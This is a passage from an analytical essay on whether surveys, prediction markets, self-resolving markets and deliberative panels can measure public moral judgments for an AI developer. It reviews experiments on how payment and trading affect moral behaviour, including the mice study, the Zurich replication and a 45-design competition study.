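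Even a perfect market on this contract only forecasts opinion. The developer also has to run the survey to pay the traders, and the survey reveals the 60% anyway. The market is more useful if the developer has 200 moral questions and can afford to survey only five. The developer could open a market on each question, choose five at random after trading ends, and cancel the trades on the rest. Each contract would then have a 2.5% chance of being settled, so the stakes would have to be 40 times as large to give traders the same incentive.

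The developer should also keep traders out of the survey. In a survey of 1,000 people, one false answer changes the payout by a tenth of a cent per contract. Someone who held 10,000 contracts could gain $10 by lying.

### Betting on the majority

A contract that pays $1 if most people approve gives the developer even less information. Everyone should value it at the full dollar whether 60% or 90% of people approve, so the developer can't tell from the price how large the majority is.

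A different threshold works better. The table compares three contracts, with prices in cents, and ignores sampling error in the survey.

| The contract pays | Opening price | Value to someone who disapproves | Value to someone who approves | Final price if 60% approve | Final price if 90% approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent per percentage point of approval | 75 | 66 | 78 | 60 | 90 |
| $1 if more than 50% approve | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
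| $1 if more than 75% approve | 50 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 100 |

The last contract reveals the level of approval only because the example allows just two levels. Real approval could be at any level, so the developer would need contracts at several thresholds, or one that pays per percentage point of approval.

These prices are easy to misread. A price of 60 cents means an expected approval of 60% if the contract pays by the percentage point, but a 60% chance that most people approve if it pays on the majority. A headline such as "the market gives it 60%" could mean either.

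### Betting on a panel's verdict

A contract could also pay according to what a panel thinks after deliberating. Suppose the developer plans a deliberative poll and will pay 1 cent per percentage point of approval in the final questionnaire. If traders expect approval to fall from 60% to 45% once the panel has heard from deceived patients, the price should be about 45 cents. To make money, a trader has to consider which arguments will persuade the panel.

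This brings the market closer to moral reasoning, but a trader still earns nothing for being right about the lie. If the woman who disapproves thinks her arguments are sound but expects the panel to side with the family out of sympathy, she should buy.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, suggest a related design for a developer with access to people it trusts. These people trade last, after seeing all the earlier prices, and everyone else's pay depends on where they leave the price. Another proposal settles long-term contracts by the price in a separate market for experts. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, object that an organiser who already knows who the experts are has less need for a market. A developer who wants a panel to represent the public doesn't have this problem, because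 it can choose the members at random.

The panel must not see the price before it answers. Otherwise its members might take a price of 45 cents as a sign of what sensible people think, which could move their answers toward the forecast. Traders would also gain by influencing the briefing materials or contacting panel members.

### Bayesian markets

Baillon's Bayesian markets use bets to find out people's own opinions. Each participant first answers yes or no to the question. The organiser then draws a random price for an asset whose value is the share of participants who said yes. The organiser asks everyone who said yes whether they want to buy the asset at that price, and everyone who said no whether they want to sell it.

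Suppose the asset would be worth $100 if everyone approved, and its price can range from $0 to $100. If others are honest, the man who approves expects it to be worth $78, while the woman who disapproves expects $66. At any price between the two, he wants to buy and she wants to sell. The organiser sells to people who said yes only if most of those who said no are willing to sell at that price, and buys from people who said no only if most of those who said yes are willing to buy. Trades therefore happen only between $66 and $78.

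The woman has a 12% chance of getting a price in that range, and her average profit there is $6, so she expects to earn 72 cents by answering honestly. If she falsely says yes, she can only buy, and she would want to buy only below $66. The organiser doesn't sell at those prices, so she expects to earn nothing. The same reasoning applies to the man, with buying and selling reversed.

This is simpler than the Bayesian Truth Serum because nobody has to forecast a percentage. It also removes the reward for everyone giving the same answer, since nobody would be left to trade with. Baillon shows that people can still have an incentive to answer honestly when their starting beliefs differ somewhat, and that an adapted version works with as few as four participants.

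Like the Bayesian Truth Serum, these markets can reward people for lying when their own views give them no information about other people's. The woman whose small church teaches that all lying is sinful still expects the asset to be worth $75. If she truthfully says no, she can profit only by selling between $75 and $78, and she expects to earn 4.5 cents. If she lies and says yes, she can buy between $66 and $75 and expects to earn 40.5 cents, nine times as much.

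Baillon warns against using these markets where people misjudge how common a behaviour is because everyone hides it, or where some people see themselves as fundamentally different from the rest. He also expects the markets to work less well on sensitive subjects. In the running example, if the woman would pay $1 to avoid the embarrassment of being honest, the asset's maximum value would have to be about $139 to make up for it.

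The experimental evidence is mixed. *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2024) tested a similar method by asking people to guess which of two boxes of marbles was the right one. They could do extra unpaid work to see a marble from that box. Lehmann reports that people who bet on one another's answers did more of this work than people without such bets, but less than people who bet on the box itself. In a second experiment, the method raised the share who admitted to breaking rules on infectious disease by 10%, but participants said they understood the task less well. In another experiment, a Bayesian market did not make answers more truthful than simply asking.

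*Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025) also uses the profits to choose an answer. The developer would trust the people who said yes if buyers make money, and the people who said no if sellers do. Suppose 60% approve and the price is $70. The asset is worth $60, so each seller gains $10 and each buyer loses $10, and the method picks "disapprove" even though most people approve. On a moral question, this has the same weakness as the surprisingly popular rule, because the sellers' profit may show only that the price was too high an estimate of approval.

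### Markets that pay out on their own price

In a self-resolving market, a contract pays its own closing price, so nobody has to run a survey or convene a panel to settle it. But a trader who can set the closing price can make her own bet succeed.

Under the formula given earlier, with b at $100, a trader could push the price from 50 to 90 cents by buying about 220 contracts for $161. If the market closed immediately, the contracts would pay $198, and she would make $37 whatever anyone thought about the diagnosis. If each contract instead paid $1 only if an outside event with a 60% chance occurred, she would lose an average of $29 on the same trade.

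Srinivasan and colleagues designed their market to remove this incentive. Traders arrive one at a time and each trades once. After each trade, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few traders receive a flat fee, and everyone else's pay depends on how much closer they moved the price to its final level. A false report has little effect on the final price if enough people trade honestly afterwards. An organiser who wants an average of 100 traders with performance-based pay and 20 with flat fees would close the market with probability 1/120 after each trade.

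Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if traders share a prior, reason perfectly and have independent evidence about the answer. These conditions suit a question such as whether approval is 60% or 90%. For the question of whether hiding the diagnosis is wrong, they require moral views to be independent evidence of a shared moral truth, much as Condorcet's theorem does. The market also has an equilibrium in which nobody moves the price, but traders whose pay depends on performance earn nothing in it.

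Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams think that traders in a self-resolving market will usually take the question at face value, because the question is the only thing they can all be sure the others have noticed. They tested this with six people, who bet on the share of black balls in an imaginary urn after seeing balls drawn from it. The typical error was 11 percentage points in ten self-resolving markets and 18 in ten ordinary ones. One participant said they couldn't see what to do except bet on the evidence. The experiment was too small for statistical tests. Participants were also told that the price represented the market's judgment about the urn, which may have encouraged them to take the question at face value.

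Larger tests haven't settled the matter. Lehmann describes a later experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij in which self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones, but so few participants passed a comprehension check that many may not have understood the difference between the two. In another experiment, with 78 people, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than ordinary ones and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

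Traders also have only one obvious way to take a question about an urn at face value. But a trader asked whether hiding a diagnosis is wrong could bet on her own judgment or on the respectable answer, and she may expect other traders to choose the respectable one.

Osipov and Osipov propose adding a chat to a self-resolving play-money market. Traders would have a reason to explain what they know, because they would profit if they persuaded others and the price moved their way. The proposal is meant for scientific hypotheses that a group could prove by combining its members' evidence. In a moral argument, a trader could profit as much by telling an emotional story as by giving a good reason.

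### Guesses about guesses

The economist John Maynard Keynes described the danger in 1936 using an imagined newspaper competition. Readers pick the prettiest faces from a set of photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choices best match the average choice. A sensible reader tries to work out, in Keynes's words, "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", instead of picking the faces she likes or even those she thinks others like.

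Economists have studied this kind of reasoning with a game. Everyone chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If people chose at random, the average would be 50 and the best choice would be 33. If everyone worked that out, the best choice would be 22, then 15, and so on down to 0. In experiments that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, first guesses averaged about 37, so the winning number was about 25. A player who followed the logic all the way to 0 would have lost. When groups played several rounds, their guesses moved towards 0.

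To win, players have to judge how many steps ahead the others will think. The woman who disapproves of hiding the diagnosis faces a similar problem in a self-resolving market on how many people approve. She expects 66% to approve, but she may think other traders will overestimate approval and push the closing price to 80 cents. She would then expect to profit by buying at 70 cents, even though she thinks the lie is wrong and that fewer than 70% of people approve of it.

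In the number game, careful reasoners always move towards 0, because each step multiplies the guess by two-thirds. In a market that pays out on its own price, traders could settle on the honest forecast, a round number or yesterday's price. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams point out that stock traders usually consider how companies are doing, even though stock prices depend on what other people will pay. But shareholders can also receive dividends, which depend on a company's profits. A contract on the morality of a lie provides no similar payment that depends on whether the lie is actually wrong.

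### Disputes decided by vote

Even contracts on ordinary events can lead to arguments about what happened. Polymarket, which Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) calls the largest prediction-market platform, settles disputes through a service called UMA. Owners of UMA's digital tokens vote on the answer, and those with more tokens at stake have more voting power. According to DL News, they vote in secret, and anyone who votes against the majority pays a penalty. Like a matching payment, this penalty gives voters a reason to choose the answer they expect most others to choose.

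In 2025, traders bet $242 million on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July. In late June he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket and trousers that many news reports called a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the market first resolved to "yes", but UMA's intervention changed the result to "no". Traders alleged manipulation both times. In the last vote, 93.25% of the voting power supported "no" and 5.44% "yes", according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*.

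Some voters may have thought he hadn't worn a suit, or that the contract's wording required a stricter test. But a voter who thought it was a suit and expected the others to say "no" would have lost money by voting honestly, so these figures don't show that 93% of voters thought he hadn't worn one. Critics also worry that people with many tokens could bet on a market and then vote for the result that pays them. UMA's chief executive told DL News he had seen no evidence of such collusion, and UMA has settled thousands of disputes without incident. *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, from Web3 Is Going Just Great, reports that in an earlier dispute, over a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States, one large holder's votes helped keep the result at "yes" although the countries had not agreed one.

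Kleros, an online arbitration service, uses juries instead. It draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its tokens, and those who deposit more are more likely to be selected. Jurors who vote with the majority earn fees and a share of the tokens that the others forfeit. If the losing side appeals, a larger jury hears the case, and the first jurors' pay depends on the final verdict. They therefore have to guess what later jurors will decide.

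A briber can also sway such votes without paying anything, as Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described in 2015. Suppose jurors earn $1 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. Someone who wants "approve" to win promises $1.10 to every juror who votes "approve", but only if "approve" loses. A juror who votes "approve" now earns $1 if it wins and $1.10 if it loses. A juror who votes "disapprove" earns nothing if "approve" wins and $1 if it loses. Every juror does better by voting "approve", so it wins and the briber owes nothing.

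Moral words leave even more room for dispute than "suit" does. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a contract that stalled over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace. If a contract paid out when helping the family was "wrong", voters would have to decide what the word means as well as judge the case, and they would earn the most by predicting which meaning the others would choose. Members of a deliberative panel who are paid a flat fee have no financial reason to predict each other's choices.

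### Money and confidence

A market gives more influence to people who bet more. In a standard economic model, traders stake the share of their money that will make it grow fastest in the long run, and the price equals the average of their probabilities, weighted by how much money each has. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a panel approves of hiding the diagnosis. The 60% of traders who approve think there is an 80% chance that it will, and the 40% who disapprove think there is a 30% chance. If everyone has the same amount of money, the price is:

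0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60 cents

If each person who disapproves has three times as much money as each person who approves, the price falls to about 47 cents, although nobody has changed their mind. *Condorcet Markets* (Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi, 2023) proves more generally that, under its assumptions, the option with the highest price is the one that would win a majority vote in which voters have certain weights.

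When a contract depends on an outside event, rich traders who bet badly lose money to better-informed traders, which limits their influence over time. In a market that pays out on its own price, rich traders can help their bets succeed by trading enough to move the price.

More confident people tend to bet more. This helps on factual questions if they have better evidence. *Collective Revelation* describes a method meant to give people with more private evidence more influence on the combined forecast. On a moral question, however, people may be confident because they have never heard the other side. People who think gambling is wrong may not trade at all, so the market would leave out some people because of their moral views. People who can't afford to lose money may not trade either. Some experiments also suggest that trading weakens people's moral restraint.

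The developer can remove initial differences in wealth by giving everyone the same amount of play money. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams cite research that found no difference in accuracy between play-money and real-money markets on politics and sports. But traders who predict earlier prices well still accumulate more play money, which gives them more influence over later prices.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

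Under futarchy, the form of government Hanson proposes in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013), voters would decide what they want and market speculators would estimate how to get it. Elected representatives would define and oversee a measure of national welfare. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson said he wants to change how democracy handles information but "leave the value part alone".

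A developer could use the same division of labour. Suppose the public votes to judge outcomes by a score from 0 to 100 that combines patients' wellbeing with trust between family members. The developer opens two markets, one on the policy that its assistant helps families hide diagnoses and one on the policy that it refuses. Contracts in each market pay according to the score if the developer adopts that policy, and the developer cancels all trades on the other. If the prices are 62 for helping and 58 for refusing, it lets the assistant help.

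Someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself will object that the score leaves this out. Hanson's welfare measure can include it, because it can count actions that people consider good or bad apart from their consequences. If the public voted to deduct 10 points for a policy of deception, the score for helping would fall to 52 and the developer would choose refusal. The decision would then depend on the size of the deduction, which voters set. Traders could predict how patients would react, but they couldn't tell the developer how many points to deduct for lying.

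Prices for different policies can also mislead. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of a health measure that governments adopt only when many people are dying. Traders would correctly expect more deaths where the measure is in force, even if it saves lives. The economist Tyler Cowen has questioned the division between values and beliefs because he doubts that people can separate the two so easily. For instance, whether deception harms a patient who never discovers it depends partly on what counts as harm.

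Hanson's division gives a good reason not to treat a price as a moral verdict. But traders can bet on what a panel would conclude after hearing the arguments, because that is a matter of fact. These forecasts would help a developer that has hundreds of moral questions and can afford only a few panels. If a survey finds 60% approval of hiding the diagnosis and traders expect a panel to reach 45%, deliberation is likely to change the result, and the developer has a reason to convene a panel on that question before training the assistant.

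The developer would also have to send some questions to panels at random, whatever their prices. If panels met only when traders expected a surprising verdict, no panel would test a forecast that opinion would stay the same, so traders would lose no money when it was wrong.

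## Whether payment and trading change the judgment being measured

A bonus can change what people report or what they think. Suppose 60% of unpaid respondents approve of the assistant helping to hide the diagnosis, compared with 70% of respondents whom the developer pays for matching other people's answers. Some of the paid group may have hidden their objection to earn the money. Others may have sincerely come to approve because they thought about the family for longer or began to treat the question as a guessing game.

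To find out which happened, the developer could ask both groups again a month later, in private and with no bonus. If approval in the paid group drops back to 60%, the bonus probably changed only what people reported. If approval stays at 70%, some people have probably changed their minds, although others may only want to be consistent with their first answer.

### The crowding-out argument

Economists and psychologists use the term *motivation crowding-out* for the weakening of a moral or personal motive when someone introduces a material incentive. Applied to moral questions, the argument runs as follows:

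1. People read an incentive as a sign of what kind of situation they are in, and money suggests a transaction, in which it is acceptable to look after oneself.
2. Once people see a situation as a transaction, their moral motives have less influence on them.
3. Someone whose moral motives have weakened gives less weight to moral considerations when judging a case.
4. Paid answers to moral questions are therefore less moral than unpaid ones.

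Bowles (2008), in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, reviewed 41 experiments that bear on the first two steps. Incentives undermined ethical motives in most of the experiments and strengthened them in a few. His best-known example comes from six day-care centres in Haifa, which began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Parents then came late twice as often, and kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine 12 weeks later. Bowles suggests that the fine turned lateness into something parents could buy, but he accepts that other explanations are possible. For instance, parents may have learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen to them.

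Another of his examples is a game played in rural Colombia by people who depend on local forests. Each player chose how much to take from a shared resource, and at first they took an amount about halfway between the selfish amount and the amount best for the group. Members of some groups could then talk to one another, and they took less. Other groups faced a fine too small to make restraint profitable. These groups held back at first, but in the last three rounds they acted almost entirely out of self-interest and gave up only a fifth as much income to protect the forest as the groups that could talk.

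Later evidence for crowding-out is weaker. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) turned the day-care study into a survey. Fines deterred lateness with very little sign of crowding-out, and respondents went back to their original behaviour when the fines ended. This doesn't refute the Haifa result, because people who imagine being fined may not act like people who really are late. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* notes that early studies often found crowding-out, but incentives have since succeeded in many cases. A meta-analysis by Irsova covers the related question of whether money improves performance. After a correction for journals' preference for striking results, the effect was zero or tiny in field experiments and weak in laboratories. An average near zero could mean that crowding-out cancels the benefit of the money, or that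 both effects are small.

The third step has the least support, because these experiments measured what people did. A parent who pays the fine and arrives late may still think lateness is inconsiderate. It is also unclear which answer about the diagnosis would be "less moral". Payment could weaken either compassion or honesty, which are both moral motives, so the argument doesn't predict whether approval would rise or fall.

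### Money for a mouse's life

The best-known experiment on trading and morals, reported in *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013), used laboratory mice. Some participants chose alone between receiving €10 and saving a mouse. Others bargained in pairs, as a "buyer" and a "seller", over how to split €20. If they agreed, the mouse died. Of the people who decided alone, 46% took the money. In the paired market, 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. The same comparison with morally neutral goods showed only small differences. Falk and Szech concluded that market interaction makes people give less weight to harming others.

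Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, objected that the labels on the two conditions should be swapped, because shoppers usually take or leave a fixed price, as the people deciding alone did, and seldom haggle. They also pointed out that about the same share of mice died in both conditions, 45.9% when people decided alone and 47.7% in the paired market.

Falk and Szech had argued that this similarity was itself a sign of moral decline. A deal needs two willing people, so if traders had the same values as people deciding alone, only 0.459 × 0.459 = 21% of pairs should have made one. Breyer and Weimann replied that this calculation assumes both traders would settle for €10. Someone who would accept €4 can make a deal with someone who insists on €15, so the expected share of deals is higher than 21%. How much higher depends on the lowest price each trader would accept.

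Their other objection was that several things had changed at once. Unlike the people deciding alone, the traders bargained over the price, shared responsibility with a partner and played ten rounds, of which only one counted.

*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) separated the effect of trading from the effect of repetition. Participants in Zurich could share up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they took the money, the researchers would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. Some participants bargained in pairs, while others decided alone which splits with a passive partner they would accept. Within each group, some people decided once and others ten times.

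The table shows the share of people willing to take 10 francs or less. For people who played ten rounds, it gives one figure based on the lowest price each person accepted and another based on their median price.

| | One decision | Ten rounds, lowest price | Ten rounds, median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

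Bartling and colleagues show that Falk and Szech's comparison can't establish that markets erode morals. Comparing a single decision made alone with ten rounds of bargaining, as Falk and Szech did, gives a gap of 33 percentage points, but the gap nearly disappears when both groups decide the same number of times. With about 100 people in each group, the data can't rule out a difference of ten points in either direction, and Bartling and colleagues don't claim that markets never erode morals.

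The effect of repetition comes partly from how the researchers counted. Falk and Szech used each person's lowest price across the ten rounds, so anyone who gave in once counted as willing. Someone with a 10% chance of giving in each time has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten rounds (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In the Zurich experiment, people who named the same price every time were no more willing to take the money than people who decided only once, so the whole increase came from people who changed their price. Bartling and colleagues suggest that these people may have treated a generous choice in one round as permission for a selfish one in another. Occasional lapses may not explain the whole effect, because the median price, which is less sensitive to a single lapse, also gave a higher figure than one decision did.

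An annotator may judge hundreds of similar cases, and this repetition may itself affect their judgments. A developer who compares paid with unpaid annotators should therefore give both groups the same number of cases. Otherwise, the developer may mistake an effect of repetition for an effect of payment.

### Forty-five experiments on one question

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tested how much the answer to whether competition affects moral behaviour depends on the choice of experiment. They invited research teams to design an online experiment on this question, randomly picked 50 of the 95 submitted designs, and ran the 45 that the teams completed. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to these designs, about 400 to each.

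The teams interpreted the question very differently. In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and could earn a bonus for reporting more than a rival, which tempted them to exaggerate. In another, people competed for £10 by positioning sliders on a screen and then chose how much of 50p to give to charity. In a third, people received symbolic medals for performance and could then pay a little to raise or lower the earnings of others in their group.

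Huber and colleagues analysed all 45 designs in the same way. Competition made behaviour significantly worse in seven and significantly better in two, at the usual 5% level, and had no significant effect in the other 36. The pooled effect was −0.086 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.144 to −0.027. With an effect of that size, the average person in the competitive condition would rank about 47th from the bottom among 100 people who weren't competing. The gap in Falk and Szech's experiment is about 0.6 standard deviations by a common conversion, or about seven times as large.

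The designs also differed by more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effects varied from design to design with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. The typical sampling error within one design was 0.108. Together these give the uncertainty of a single experiment:

√(0.169² + 0.108²) ≈ 0.20

A team that ran one of these designs could therefore expect a result anywhere from −0.48 to +0.31, from appreciable harm to appreciable benefit. Recruiting more people would narrow this range only a little, to between −0.42 and +0.25 even with unlimited participants. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten.

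A small p-value in one experiment shows that its result is unlikely to be luck, but not that another reasonable design would give the same result. The pooled estimate is a better guide to the average effect of competition, and the spread indicates how far a particular case may be from that average. A developer's own payment scheme amounts to another design beyond the 45 tested, and the developer can't predict the direction of its effect from the average. Huber and colleagues also couldn't say which features mattered. The kind of moral behaviour, the presence of a prize and the link between behaviour and winning together explained only about 6% of the variation.

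The average is uncertain. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly showed no significant effect. In four designs, people dropped out of the two conditions at different rates, and excluding those designs shrinks the estimate to −0.066. All the experiments took place online among strangers, and a contest for a bonus is usually not a market.

### What asking and betting can change

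An unpaid question can also affect people. In *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments* (Kurschilgen, 2023), 320 people made 36 choices about dividing money with someone else. In each, they could give up 10 tokens to raise or lower the other person's earnings. Before learning whether they would decide or receive, some had to say which option in each choice they found morally right. Their answers were private and didn't affect their pay.

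People who had answered this question gave up more money, an average of 71 tokens compared with 37. They also disagreed more about what to give it up for. When the other person was richer, some paid 10 tokens to give that person up to 84 more, which increased the total, while others paid 10 tokens to take up to 84 away, which reduced inequality. The standard deviation of these choices rose from 33 tokens to 44.

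Participants' stated opinions were more divided than their choices. Kurschilgen attributes this to a shared interest in money, which makes the choices of people with different ideals of fairness more alike, and suggests that asking about morality weakens that influence. If so, a developer should expect more disagreement when it asks people what is right than when it observes what they do, and that disagreement isn't a fault in the survey.

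The experiment doesn't show that reflection changed anyone's opinion, because Kurschilgen had no record of what the people he didn't ask thought was right. Those he did ask saw their earlier answers on the screen while they chose, so some may have acted on them only to avoid contradicting themselves. Still, a question that can alter later choices may also alter later answers. If a developer compares a paid survey with an unpaid one, both should contain the same questions in the same order, including any that ask for predictions, because these may also influence moral answers.

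More direct evidence suggests that trading can change opinions. *Participating in a climate prediction market can increase concern about global warming* (Cerf, Matz and Maciver) reports two studies that gave people $20 to bet on events such as future carbon dioxide levels. In the first, with 143 people chosen for their firm belief or disbelief in global warming, betting had no overall effect on concern. In the second, 664 people with less extreme views bet for 35 days on either the climate or sport and entertainment. Those who bet on the climate ended up slightly more concerned (by 0.08 standard deviations) and slightly more supportive of action (by 0.09).

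They also answered about 1.6 more questions correctly on a 20-question test of climate knowledge, a much larger change (0.52 standard deviations). So they may have become more concerned because they had learned something, which is different from coming to see the climate as a transaction. The analysis covered only people who placed at least 15 bets, and frequent bettors may have been unusually willing to learn. Traders who bet on what a panel will decide about the diagnosis might similarly read about how patients react to deception. Their opinions would then no longer represent the public's, so the developer has another reason to leave them out of its survey.

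### From conduct to judgment

Someone who takes €10 and lets a mouse die may still think it wrong. Bartling and colleagues asked a separate group of 62 people how most participants would rate taking 20 francs instead of letting the donation go ahead, and paid those who gave the most common answer. All but one chose "somewhat" or "very" inappropriate. Yet 62% of the people who decided once, alone, were willing to take 20 francs or less.

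A developer writing a specification needs judgments about other people's cases, such as what an assistant should do for a family the respondent will never meet. A respondent paid a flat fee doesn't face the temptation these experiments created, so the experiments give little reason to think the fee would make her judgment more lenient. The closest evidence on paid answers is consistent with this, since bonuses for predicting social norms did not make people more tolerant of a company that put profit first. But those answers were predictions, and a bonus might affect personal judgments differently.

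When the payment depends on the answer, it can again tempt people to lie. The woman who disapproves of hiding the diagnosis can earn an extra 32 cents on average by telling the developer that she approves. The experiments on conduct are relevant here because 23 of the 45 designs studied cheating or deception. These designs help to predict whether she will report her judgment honestly, but not whether the bonus will change the judgment itself.

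User ratings used to train an assistant can also be affected by what the rater gains, even when nobody is paid. A man who has just received the false explanation he wanted for his mother may rate it highly because it solved his problem. His rating is closer to the choice in the mouse experiment than to a survey answer.
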